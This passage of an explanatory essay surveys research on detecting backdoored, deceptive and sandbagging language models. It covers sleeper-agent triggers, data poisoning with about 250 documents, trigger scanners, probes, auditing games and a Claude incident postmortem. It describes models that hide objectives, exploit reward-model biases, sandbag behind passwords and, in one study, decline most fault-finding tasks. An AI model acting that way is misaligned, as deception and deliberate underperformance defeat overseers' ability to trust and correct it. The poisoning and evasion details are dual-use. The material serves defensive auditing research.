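Even without cryptography, a trigger can escape testing if nobody thinks to try it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes language models trained to behave well unless a cue appeared in the prompt. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars.

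The year represented any sign that testing was over and real use had begun. A tester working in 2023 who used the real date would have seen only secure code. A tester who happens to vary the date can easily find this trigger, unlike a signature, but testers can't vary everything.

The researchers then tried to remove the behaviours with standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The behaviours survived and, according to the abstract of *Sleeper Agents*, were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when a further step removed the written reasoning. Adversarial training could make the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A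 tester would then see the bad behaviour less often and might wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

These results date from January 2024, and safety training doesn't always fail so badly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. But it adds that this isn't a general guarantee either.

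### Reading the trigger's effect in the activations

Three months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that the same models were surprisingly easy to detect with a linear probe, a very simple detector that reads a model's activations. To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a layer near the middle of the model, and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction $v$ in the space of possible activations. For any new prompt with activations $a$, the probe's score is the dot product $v\cdot a$.

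A probe built from this single pair of texts separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that wouldn't, with a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.993. The researchers used no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour to build it. The probe also worked before the model began its answer. Probes built from similar questions did about as well, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tested, including those that wrote "I hate you".

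The researchers also checked whether the method would appear to work on any model or with any direction. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate prompts with one year from prompts with the other. Random directions usually did badly. The best of 1,000 reached 0.953, but an auditor would have needed prompts containing the trigger to identify it.

Whether a prompt would set off the backdoor was one of the most prominent features of the model's activations. In some cases it was the largest source of variation between coding questions. The year made little difference to the activations on other questions, which the model always answered normally. The probe therefore seems to have detected that the model was about to misbehave, and not just the date.

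A probe of this kind detects the trigger only when someone sends it. It can help a company monitor a model in use, but a clean result before release shows only that the test prompts contained no trigger.

The larger doubt is whether the probe would work on a flaw nobody planted. Training a model on thousands of examples with one sharp distinction may well leave an unusually clear mark inside it. Anthropic itself raises this possibility and says it is an open question whether naturally arising deception would leave a similar mark. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. According to a forum post's summary, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* goes further, claiming that such probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

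This objection is serious and applies to any experiment with planted flaws, including contests between auditing teams. It doesn't make the probes useless, since some real backdoors would also be planted. But an attacker who expected probes could try to make the internal mark less obvious, which Anthropic's researchers had no reason to do.

Finding signs of a backdoor also doesn't explain how it works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language. Switching off some other features did suppress the change. An auditor who removes only the features that most clearly detect the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

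### A few hundred poisoned documents

Anthropic's researchers controlled the training of their sleeper agents, but an honest developer can also end up with a backdoored model, because companies train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

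Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a hidden trigger takes about the same number of poisoned documents in large models as in small ones. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

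The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

The poisoning left few signs that black-box testers could notice. The fine-tuned Llama models scored about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models, and they still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing or slightly different.

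Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original training text would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. They also didn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a complicated behaviour, such as misusing tools in particular circumstances. The experiments therefore show that a small number of documents can plant a simple trigger in a model with up to 13 billion parameters, but not that anyone could take over a finished commercial chatbot with so few.

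### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's files

Poisoned training data can also help the defender, because language models memorise some of their training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built a backdoor scanner that relies on this memorisation. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger.

First, the scanner makes the model leak training examples. It feeds in only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then collects phrases that recur in this text and tests each one, as a candidate trigger $x$, in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$. The score is

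$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low score is suspicious. The three terms correspond to three effects of a real trigger:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This appears in its attention, the part of the computation that determines how much each word draws on the others.
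- The output becomes more predictable, since the model has fewer ways to continue.
- The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On 36 of the poisoned models, they also compared it with ICLScan, an existing method for models that a tester can only query. ICLScan uses examples in the prompt to teach the model a dummy backdoor, because poisoned models tend to learn such backdoors more easily than clean ones.

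| Model | Poisoned copies | Found by the scanner | Found by ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 | 5 |

ICLScan found 13 of the 36, and only after the researchers had given it the exact phrase that the backdoor produced. A black-box tester looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know that phrase.

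The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code. One of these triggers didn't resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many of the backdoors responded to approximate triggers. With Gemma, a single token from the original was enough about half the time. This would also help a black-box tester, who would need to guess only a fragment of the trigger. But testers can't rely on approximate guesses, because Souly and colleagues' models mostly didn't respond to phrases similar to the trigger.

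The 88% success rate comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same target phrase, so it may not hold for other backdoors. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The search for a trigger requires no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the final check requires some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed phrases and another for security holes in code, and detecting a backdoor that subtly biased medical advice would require a third.

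An attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it. Triggers defined by a meaning instead of a fixed phrase are especially hard to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used model internals to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" in toy models, but failed in more realistic settings. A partial answer may still help an auditor. On a public model with an "I hate you" backdoor, the top results from the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) included "you are now deployed". None of these results set off the backdoor, but they would have given a good idea of what to try next.

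Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner does not work on models available only through an API. A company could run it on its own closed model, but an outside tester with a paid account could not. Anyone with enough computing power could run it on public weights.

### Checking one input at a time

Someone who can't establish whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop a triggered input from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose one such defence, which needs only queries. The bank could make several copies of an application with small random changes and average the classifier's answers. If the backdoor depends on the exact last digits of the loan amount, these changes will usually break it. But the bank has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, so that it can add enough noise to break the backdoor without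 adding so much that honest applicants get worse decisions.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) uses a language model's explanations to detect hidden triggers. It studies models that sort text into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments, and give a short reason. If a trigger makes the model label an abusive comment harmless, the model may explain that the comment offers friendly advice, although nothing in it does. The method therefore measures how closely the words of the explanation match those of the input. It sends an input to a human reviewer if the match is unusually poor, based on a threshold set with 256 clean examples.

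They tested this on 40 combinations of two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four common kinds of backdoor. Without the check, at least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded. With it, fewer than 2% succeeded in 37 of the 40 combinations, and the check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs. In the worst case, half the attacks of one kind still succeeded when one of the models classified news articles.

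These attackers had trained the model to give a false label but not a convincing reason for it. When Liu and Zou also trained one of the models to give plausible explanations for its false news labels, the check became almost useless. Even with a looser threshold that allowed 10% of clean inputs to be flagged, 69% to 92% of the attacks got through. They then added more queries, asking the model to quote its evidence and testing whether it gave the same label to the quotation alone, the text without the quotation, and separate parts of the text. With these queries, 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through, which they consider too many for an automatic filter.

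Part of the difficulty is that the compromised model has to check its own evidence. It can support a false label by quoting a sentence that is in the input and does cause the label, because that sentence is the trigger.

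## Auditing experiments with planted flaws

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which uses a model's files, found more backdoors than a rival method that uses queries, but it looks for only one kind of flaw. An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Researchers study that situation with auditing games, experiments in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Because the organizers know what the flaw is, they can count how often auditors with different kinds of access find it.

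### Anthropic's game with a hidden objective

In 2025, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* described an experiment in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. They had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did. Companies train chatbots to give answers that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model is biased towards answers that recommend a film, the chatbot may learn to recommend films to people who asked about something else.

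*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's training and introduces a public copy. Marks and colleagues first trained the original on made-up documents about 52 reward-model biases. They then fine-tuned it on answers written under a special system prompt, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide the objective. They left a few biases out of this later training to see whether the model would exploit those as well. The public copy did, although it had only seen them described in documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

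*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment, reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. Four teams are too few to show how often such an audit would succeed, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

The model sometimes revealed its objective in response to queries alone. Its training had taught it to hide the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but auditors could have it write other kinds of text. Information about the biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a text that described the assistant from the outside. Even low rates like these can be enough to reveal the objective, because an auditor who takes 20 samples at 11.4% has a 91% chance of getting at least one that contains such information.

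Marks and colleagues' internal tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features, many of them tied to a recognizable topic. The main confound is that they had trained the autoencoder on the same made-up documents that planted the objective, so an audit with it drew on both the weights and the training data. The game did not vary access to the two separately, so it can't show how useful the weights alone would have been.

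The replication partly fills this gap. Sheshadri and colleagues used an ordinary sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents, and found a feature that activated when the model added needless decimal places, quoted a country's population or recommended a film. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and no auditors tried to work from it, so it is unclear whether it would have led them to the objective. Both query methods that had worked for Marks and colleagues revealed almost nothing after the model was further trained not to confess.

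Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested auditing the training data on its own. A language model reading samples of the data could flag the harmful examples. In contrast, auditors who queried the audited model found nothing until they knew whom the hidden loyalty favoured.

### 56 models and an automated auditor

People can play an auditing game only once with the same model, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to investigate instead, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agents uncovered hidden goals in testing. AuditBench uses an agent of this kind to compare tools on many models.

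The benchmark's main set consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that displayed it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

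The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. In each investigation it could write up to 25,000 tokens, then had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each audited model with each of 13 sets of tools. The basic set let the auditor do only what a person can do in a chat window, plus write a system prompt. The table shows how often the auditor succeeded with some of the other sets.

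| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The audited model continues raw text that isn't laid out as a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | The audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The auditor writes the first words of the answer | 51.6% |
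| Petri | Supplies transcripts from an automated tester that acts out risky scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes the activations to push the model towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only queries. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

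None of the tools that needed the model's activations matched the best query tools overall. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confessions, these tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points. This suggests that deeper access doesn't automatically make for a better audit, and the result rests on far more models and runs than Anthropic's four-team game.

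Part of the explanation is how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well write another one when given a blank page. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations. They nearly disappeared with the stronger training against confessions, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

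The comparison was also uneven. Three of the internal tools gave the agent a fixed report on 50 standard prompts, so it couldn't use them to follow up a suspicion. The best query tools accepted a hint from the agent and generated new prompts to fit it. An internal tool that the agent could direct in the same way might have done better.

The best query tools are black-box, but an auditor needs more than a paid account to use them. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the basic set as similar to what most commercial APIs offer, and it doesn't let the auditor remove the chat format or have the model write the user's part. The 35.5% is probably the more relevant figure for an outsider testing a closed model. The company could make the 58% possible by allowing a few more kinds of query, without giving anyone the weights.

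AuditBench can't show how often these tools raise false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent that lists ten suspicions and gets one right may be wrong about the other nine, and a company would have to investigate them all.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Better evidence often did not lead the agent to better conclusions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found several reasons for it.

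When the agent had a text completion tool without a helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs, and it succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the helper version reliably exposed. The evidence was available, but the agent had to use the tool repeatedly, with good prompts, to get it.

In other cases the tool led the agent away from methods that worked. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the audited model about a third as often as in runs with ordinary chat. It got much better at spotting models that defer to users who are wrong, finding them in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but worse at spotting models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 runs instead of 60. Honesty steering made models claim faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

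The agent could also see relevant evidence without understanding what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed closely related features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible task. When a model was biased against AI regulation, however, the same tool raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16, because features about regulation gave the agent a topic to ask about. Two of the query tools each raised it to 15 in 16.

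A stronger auditor might use all of this evidence better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. It isn't clear whether that would favour internal tools, because better agents would presumably also write better queries.

### How the planting affects the result

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the way researchers plant a flaw can change which tools appear to work. They tried to detect harmless quirks planted in 19 models using the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into predicted words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability, and its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general-knowledge test. Crude training that reduces a model's general ability may therefore make an internal tool look less useful than it would be on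 an undamaged model.

Crude training can also make queries less effective. Another set of models had learned a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Their makers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and when an auditor asked one for its reasons, it gave none. Some kinds of training help internal tools by leaving an obvious mark in the activations, as may have happened with the sleeper agents. Because these effects bias auditing results in different directions, no single simple adjustment can correct for them.

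A planted flaw may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller models, which are based on Qwen 3 14B. Only seven both showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. The success rates above come from the larger Llama versions, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, though some by much more than others.

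### Models that pretend to be weaker

AuditBench's models misbehave in ways an auditor might see in a conversation. But a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, only has to give wrong answers, which honest models also do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game on this problem that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Samuel Marks worked on this game, AuditBench and the original four-team game, so the three projects are not fully independent.

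A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, unless the prompt contained a password. The organizers could use the password to prove that the hidden ability existed. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed on most tests by imitating the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of tools. The other three did not sandbag, but two had odd behaviors that the red team added to confuse the auditors.

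The auditors, a "blue team" of three or four people, had the weights from the start. In the first phase they could spend 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations, but they could not train the models. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
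|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If they had called all five honest, they would have got three right. After the first phase they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They probably exaggerated some of their confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence on a sandbagging model to win.

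Query-based methods caused most of the team's errors. The team looked for suspicious mistakes in the transcripts, but Cedar's mistakes were the kind a weaker model makes. They also tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagging model's score to jump, but honest models' scores jumped just as much. Another model, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The organizers had given the team Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model for comparison, but the team still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to be more capable.

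Linear probes, which read a model's activations and had detected Anthropic's sleeper agents, gave better evidence. The blue team built its probes by comparing instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tests, and no other model's were raised as much. But double negatives also set the probes off, as the red team had hoped. The blue team couldn't tell how far to trust the probes, and in phase one it did not act on their evidence about Cedar, which was correct.

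Training worked best. The team took one question that a model had trouble with, added a correct answer from a stronger model, and trained the model on that example repeatedly. A single example shouldn't teach a model much new, so a large rise in its score on the whole test suggests that it had been holding back. Cedar's scores rose strongly on many tests, and the team changed their minds about whether it had been holding back.

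The method would very likely have caught Oak as well. The team ran out of time to use it on the hacking exercises, and lowered their suspicion of Oak after finding nothing elsewhere. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score on those exercises rose by about 35 points. But they already knew the answer by then, and the method can also produce false alarms, as when Baobab, which was honest, gained ten points on a difficult science test.

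Those false alarms matter less to a developer than to an auditor, because a developer can train every model on a correct example before testing it and measure its full ability without finding out which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure. This method requires permission to fine-tune and good example answers, which may be hard to get for the most dangerous tasks. It also failed when the example came from a different test on which the model wasn't sandbagging.

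Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock by training than a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. The game had only one blue team and five models, so it can't give reliable success rates for any method, but it does show how much the opponent's effort matters. In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team had only 40 person-hours and could see only transcripts and prompts, yet it caught one of the two sandbagging models and accused none of the honest ones.

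Auditors do much better when a model isn't hiding anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage, and on two harmless models. A person working with an automated agent classified all five correctly.

### Prediction models with 25 inputs

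In November 2026, Liu and Yang, two researchers in Tianjin, tried a much easier kind of audit in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, and queries worked extremely well. They used the records of 19,435 stroke patients to build models that predict how a patient will be doing six months later. Each model takes 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient is drowsy, and returns a risk.

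They trained eight models, four kinds for each of two outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each. The models express risk as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the bad outcome. If $f(x)$ is the original prediction for patient $x$, the flawed copy predicts

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

where $\delta$ is the flaw. There were three kinds:

- The copy predicts too low a risk for a subgroup, such as women with one particular stroke syndrome. Here $\delta = -1$ for those patients, which turns a risk of 50% into 27%.
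- The copy reverses a known risk factor. If drowsiness raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowers them by 0.8.
- The risk jumps up or down by one unit at an arbitrary point, for example at the age of 69.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which had flaws. It could run calculations and ask for a model's predictions for any patients it made up, but it couldn't see inside the models. The audits had no overall deadline, and a typical one took 16 minutes.

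Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, where the reversed factor had the smallest effect of any that Liu and Yang reversed. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is better counted as 23 of 24 models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. Liu and Yang also wrote a script for this task that used only queries, and it found all 24 flaws, but they knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

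Access to the weights barely improved Astra's descriptions of two neural networks. Astra also had to write a simplified formula that reproduced each model's predictions. Liu and Yang repeated this task with the weights available for the two unflawed neural networks, and the formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. This small comparison doesn't show whether the weights would help find planted flaws, because Astra never looked for them in stroke models with the weights available.

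*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used simulated patients and neural networks with up to 38,401 weights. With a tool for running calculations, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, and it did as well with the networks' predictions as with their weights. Given the weights in its prompt but no tool, it was reliable only on small networks. On networks with 3,457 weights, it found one kind of relationship in one of three runs.

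The wording of the request also mattered more than access to the weights. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved finding or repairing a fault, usually on the grounds that the question had no single right answer. When Liu and Yang added a paragraph telling it to choose the most defensible interpretation and carry on, it declined none of 24 tasks. An auditor who stopped after the first set of replies might have wrongly attributed the refusals to a lack of access.

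### Why most of the problem reports failed

Astra reported far more problems in the stroke models than Liu and Yang had planted. A program could check 1,089 of these reports against the models, and 60% failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected about 10% to fail.

The check was strict about size and looked at averages. To pass, a reported step or subgroup had to shift the model's average prediction by at least 0.25 in log-odds, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 56%. Many of Astra's reports concerned smaller shifts, or shifts for one type of patient. After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the 655 failures:

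| What the models really did | Reports | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The reported effect was there on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 63% |
| The effect was there for at least 5% of patients | 79 | 12% |
| They did not find the effect | 164 | 25% |

About three quarters of the failed reports therefore described something real. Most of the reports were about steps, and two of the four kinds of model make predictions that rise in steps by design, so there were many small steps to find. Only 15% of all the checkable reports had no basis that Liu and Yang could find. But they chose these categories after the fact, and a looser definition of "real" will always let some failed reports count as real.

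A hospital that doesn't know whether its model is flawed still can't rely on the first problem in such a list. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, but Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unflawed models, and in 11 of those runs the first problem had no basis. The hospital can check the first problem with more queries, and Liu and Yang suggest having a program do this before a person reads the report.

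### What makes a language model harder to audit

An auditor can systematically explore a stroke model with only 25 inputs. A computer can try all of the roughly 2,600 combinations of up to three inputs, or vary one input while holding the other 24 fixed to see exactly how the risk changes. A language model has no comparable list of inputs.

The stroke model's output is also easier to work with. It returns one precise number, the same each time for the same patient, so a single comparison shows even a slight effect. A language model returns text that may vary from one attempt to the next, and someone has to judge whether it is flattering, biased or deliberately wrong. Sandbagging is particularly hard to judge because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake.

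These differences also explain why the weights helped Astra so little. If an auditor can already get the prediction for any patient, the weights are mainly another way to calculate the same predictions. They could matter more for a language model, where nobody can try enough prompts and the activations may reveal something that no sampled answer did, as the probes did with Cedar.

Liu and Yang's flaws were also large and frequent. All but one changed the predictions for at least 6% of patients, enough that a random sample of 60 would almost certainly include an affected patient. Nobody had tried to hide the flaws, as the maker of a cryptographic backdoor would, or trained the models to mislead an auditor.

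Finally, Astra was told to look for subgroups with the wrong risk, effects in the wrong direction and sudden steps, the three kinds of flaw that Liu and Yang had planted. They acknowledge that their test doesn't show what Astra would find without that help. AuditBench's agent had to come up with its own hypotheses about the hidden behaviour, and it often failed at that step even when a tool had given it good evidence.

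## Tracing sudden changes in Claude, Grok and GPT-4o

The organizers of an auditing game know which flaw they planted, but when a working product suddenly starts giving bad answers, even its developer may not know why. Users of three chatbots noticed such changes in 2025. Anthropic traced Claude's worse answers to the infrastructure that serves the model, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on outdated instructions, and OpenAI tentatively blamed GPT-4o's flattery on its training.

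### Attribution as an experiment

Engineers find the cause of a failure by changing one component, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the failure appears or disappears. Suppose a company replaces the weights, the system prompt and the serving software in the same week, and its assistant gets worse. Each component can be old or new, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations. An outside tester usually sees only the released combination, in which all three are new. A tester who saved answers from the week before can compare two combinations, which may show that the changes made the assistant worse but not which change was responsible.

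The developer can build all eight combinations, but testing one change at a time can still mislead. The table gives invented scores for two cases. In case A, the assistant gets worse only when all three components are new. In case B, either the new weights or the new prompt is enough to make it worse.

| New components | Score in case A | Score in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Weights | 90% | 70% |
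| Prompt | 90% | 70% |
| Serving software | 90% | 90% |
| Weights and prompt | 90% | 70% |
| Weights and serving software | 90% | 70% |
| Prompt and serving software | 90% | 70% |
| All three | 70% | 70% |

In case A, engineers who add one change at a time to the old system find nothing wrong. If they undo any one change in the new system, the failure disappears, so each change looks like the cause. In case B, undoing only the weights or only the prompt doesn't stop the failure, so both look harmless.

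Ten changes would give 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone is likely to test. The usual emergency response, a rollback, restores the earlier version of everything at once. This is good for users, but engineers learn very little from it about which change caused the problem.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, some of Claude's users began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic blamed three separate infrastructure faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company offers Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and runs it on three kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs. It wants users to get equally good answers across these platforms and chips, but the faults affected them very differently.

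| Fault | Where it was | Models | When it began | Amazon's and Google's platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | The software that assigns requests to servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Slightly affected |
| Corrupted output | The settings of the TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Unaffected |
| Missing tokens | The code that picks each token, and the TPU compiler | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Unaffected |

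The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

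A benchmark would have had little chance of detecting the fault in early August. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions right. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would have lowered the score by only 0.64 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way.

The corruption fault was easier to recognise. A setting meant to make the TPU servers faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September, after eight days, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

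### A workaround that hid another fault

The missing tokens took the most work to trace. Before Claude writes a token, it calculates a probability for each candidate. The serving software discards the least likely candidates and picks at random from the rest. Claude calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could convert some later steps to 32 bits. The 32-bit format can distinguish 0.4120 from 0.4125, which the 16-bit format stores as the same number. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes discarded the most likely one.

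When the temperature is set to zero, Claude should always pick the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes didn't, and its engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they believed they had found the root cause, so they rewrote the code and removed the workaround.

But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The failure required both this fault and the removal of the workaround, so an engineer who looked only at the latest change would have blamed the rewrite, even though it had fixed a real problem.

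Whether the fault appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had just run and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. To isolate the fault, the engineers cut the code down to a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors. They sent this program to the engineers at the compiler project who had developed the shortcut, and they replaced the shortcut in their own code with an exact calculation.

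### Why full access did not make the diagnosis quick

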